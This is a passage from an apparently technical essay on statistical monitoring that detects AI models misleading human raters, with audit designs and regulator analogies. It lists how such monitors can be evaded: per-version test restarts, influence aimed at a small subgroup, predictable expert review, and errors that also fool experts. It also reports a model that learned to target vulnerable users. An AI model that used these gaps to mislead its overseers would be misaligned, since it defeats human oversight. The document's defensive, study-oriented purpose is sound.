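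These limits are based on the average number of checks before the alarm sounds. After that many checks, there is still roughly a 40% chance that it has not sounded. A 95% chance of detection takes about twice as many checks, which raises the limit to about 2.6 × √*n*, or 260 extra approvals in 10,000 cases.

Checking only a sample also weakens the limit. If raters judge a million wrong outputs and experts check 1% of them, the test has 10,000 cases. The approval rate could then rise by 1.8 points without being detected, which means about 18,300 extra approvals over a million outputs, compared with 1,830 if experts checked them all.

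A developer can lose much of this protection by restarting the test with every new version of the model. Over 100 versions with 100 checked cases each, a model could gain about 18 extra approvals per version, or about 1,830 in all. Carrying the evidence over between versions would lower the limit for the same 10,000 cases to 183. Restarting weakens the protection most for a company that updates its model several times a day.

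### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the developer knows which size of effect to look for. A test designed for a 2-point rise gains almost no evidence, on average, from a 1-point rise. A developer can fix this by running ten tests for ten different sizes, each with a tenth of the false-alarm probability. This increases the number of cases needed by only about a third, because the formula uses the logarithm of *a*.

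An uncertain baseline is harder to deal with. Mei (2006) observes in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* that most research on change detection sets the false alarm rate for a given starting distribution. A developer has to estimate that distribution. The estimate of 41% has a standard error of about five points with 100 wrong outputs, and still half a point with 10,000. If the true rate was 43% all along, a test for a 2-point rise would probably raise an alarm after about 8,400 cases even without any influence. If the model was already misleading raters when the developer measured the baseline, that influence is part of the baseline and the test will never detect it.

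The baseline can also move for reasons unrelated to AI influence. If users begin to ask harder questions, raters may accept more wrong answers even though the model has become no more persuasive. Re-estimating the baseline each month would prevent that false alarm but could hide slow influence. A rise of 0.1 points a month would be too small to notice each time but would add up to six points in five years. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for sequential alarms on deployed models but notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when systems learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them.

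Errors in the trusted labels can look like influence or hide it. Suppose raters accept 80% of correct outputs. If experts start to mislabel a few correct outputs as wrong, and these make up 5% of the "wrong" group, the measured false positive rate rises from 41% to 43%. Labeling wrong outputs as correct may be worse. When a persuasive error also fools the expert, it drops out of the calculation, so the test loses exactly the cases in which the model was most misleading.

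### Errors that raters share

Independence is probably the assumption that matters most for false alarms, and it often fails when raters work under the same conditions. For batches of *b* verdicts with correlation *ρ*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard correction, which divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ* to get the equivalent number of independent verdicts. For batches of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so detecting a 2-point rise would take about 175,000 wrong outputs instead of 8,360.

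A developer who ignored the correlation would get false alarms long before that. The probability of ever getting one is roughly *a* to the power of 1/divisor.

| Correlation within batches of 200 | Divisor | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 72% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to measure, makes false alarms a hundred times more likely. The developer can restore the guarantee by including the correlation in the likelihood ratio, but the simple formula for the number of cases then no longer applies, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

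Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that testing a reward model on held-out verdicts from the same raters can't reveal a bias those raters share, because the training and held-out verdicts both contain it.

### Influence concentrated in a few cases

Random checks protect against influence on the average case, but a model may mislead only some people. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. Suppose the false positive rate rises by 20 points for 2% of users and does not change for the rest. The overall rate then rises by 0.4 points, and a test that pools all users would need about 209,000 checked cases to detect it.

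A test on the affected group alone would need about 85 cases, which a random sample of 4,300 would contain. If the developer didn't know which of 50 equal groups was affected, testing all 50 with a suitably stricter threshold would take about 6,700 cases in total. The pooled test would still need about 30 times as many.

Li found the same problem in an experiment that lowered the quality of an AI system's answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this change, even when an expensive AI judge checked 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately did detect it.

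Splitting the data helps only if the groups match the way the model chooses whom to influence. A developer who sorts cases by topic may miss a model that targets lonely people on every topic. Checks also have to be unpredictable. If experts review only mathematics, or if the model can recognise the cases they will review, the square-root limit does not apply to the other cases.

### The same arithmetic for regulators

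A single examiner at a single bank produces too few records for this kind of test. If influence made an examiner overlook 65% of serious problems instead of 41%, and two serious problems came to light each year, collecting the 59 cases the test needs would take about 30 years. The FDIC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after at most five. The examiner would be expected to miss 14 extra problems before detection, the same number as for the raters, though one missed problem at a bank could do far more damage than one bad verdict on a chatbot's answer.

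Pooling a hundred such examiners would produce 59 cases in under four months. But the result would be an average, and a small change in every examiner could produce the same average as a large change in a few.

Florida's restaurant inspections show how much pooling can reveal. Jin and Lee report that violations per inspection averaged 7.9, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Differences between restaurants, inspectors and seasons explained only about half of the variation. The unexplained half would typically make two visits to the same restaurant differ by about seven violations, far more than the two-violation gap between new and returning inspectors. Across all 426,831 inspections, the uncertainty in that gap would be less than 0.03 violations if the inspections were independent. They aren't fully independent, because only 358 inspectors made them, but the gap is large enough to remain clear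 after a considerable correction. Pooling doesn't establish what causes the gap.

### When frequency helps

A large number of contacts makes influence easier to detect only if someone can check the outcomes. For example, a million thumbs-up ratings for business advice don't help until someone finds out whether the advice was good.

Delay in checking matters more for a fast system than for a slow one. Suppose users judge a million wrong outputs a day, influence raises their false positive rate by two percentage points, and experts check 1% of cases. The experts will have enough cases to detect the increase within a day, after about 16,700 extra approvals. If each expert label takes a week to arrive, users will give another 140,000 extra approvals before the experts can detect it. A week's delay would hardly matter for an examiner who deals with two serious problems a year.

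The sums also leave out training on the extra approvals. If the developer trains the next version on them, the effect may grow while the evidence is still accumulating. A larger effect is easier to detect, but by then the model may already have learned from many bad verdicts. Training against a fixed reward model produces no new human verdicts, so the test has nothing to monitor during that training.

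### Designs for an audit

Developers can collect the necessary evidence in three main ways, which detect different kinds of influence.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a random sample | A higher false positive rate, whatever the cause | Errors that also fool the experts |
| Repeated items with known answers | Rater drift | New ways of misleading raters that the old items don't contain |
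| Fresh raters who judge the same outputs as experienced ones | Changes that come from experience with the model | Errors that fool both groups |

Random review gives the most direct measure, but its cost is the main obstacle. Li reduced the cost by having a cheap AI judge score every answer and an expensive one score a sample, then using the sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. The full monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything, and a less sensitive version cost 21% as much. The expensive judge is still an AI model, so its verdicts can serve as trusted labels only if it judges the errors in question reliably.

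Developers may also want to check more cases when something looks suspicious. That would invalidate an ordinary significance test, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same betting idea to build tests that allow it. The auditor can choose the next cases based on earlier results and stop at any time, and the probability of a false alarm stays at or below *a*. In Li's experiments, checking more as evidence accumulated saved money on some changes but did no better than a fixed budget on the subtlest one.

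Scoring the same items repeatedly shows whether the rater or the system has changed. Li had an AI judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already labelled. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The fixed answers have to be rescored often enough to reveal a change in the judge before the main monitor attributes it to the system.

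Repeating items works well for an AI judge that doesn't remember earlier sessions, but people may recognise them. For human raters, developers could draw from a large pool of items with known answers and leave long gaps between repeats. Repeated items would also not have revealed the main effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which came from a change in the outputs.

A developer that uses fresh raters doesn't need a known baseline, because it compares two groups at the same time and harder questions affect both. This takes a larger sample, because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a 2-point difference requires up to about 16,700 verdicts on wrong outputs from each group, although having both groups judge the same outputs should reduce this. The fresh raters also need to be new to the model's style, and people who use chatbots every day may not be.
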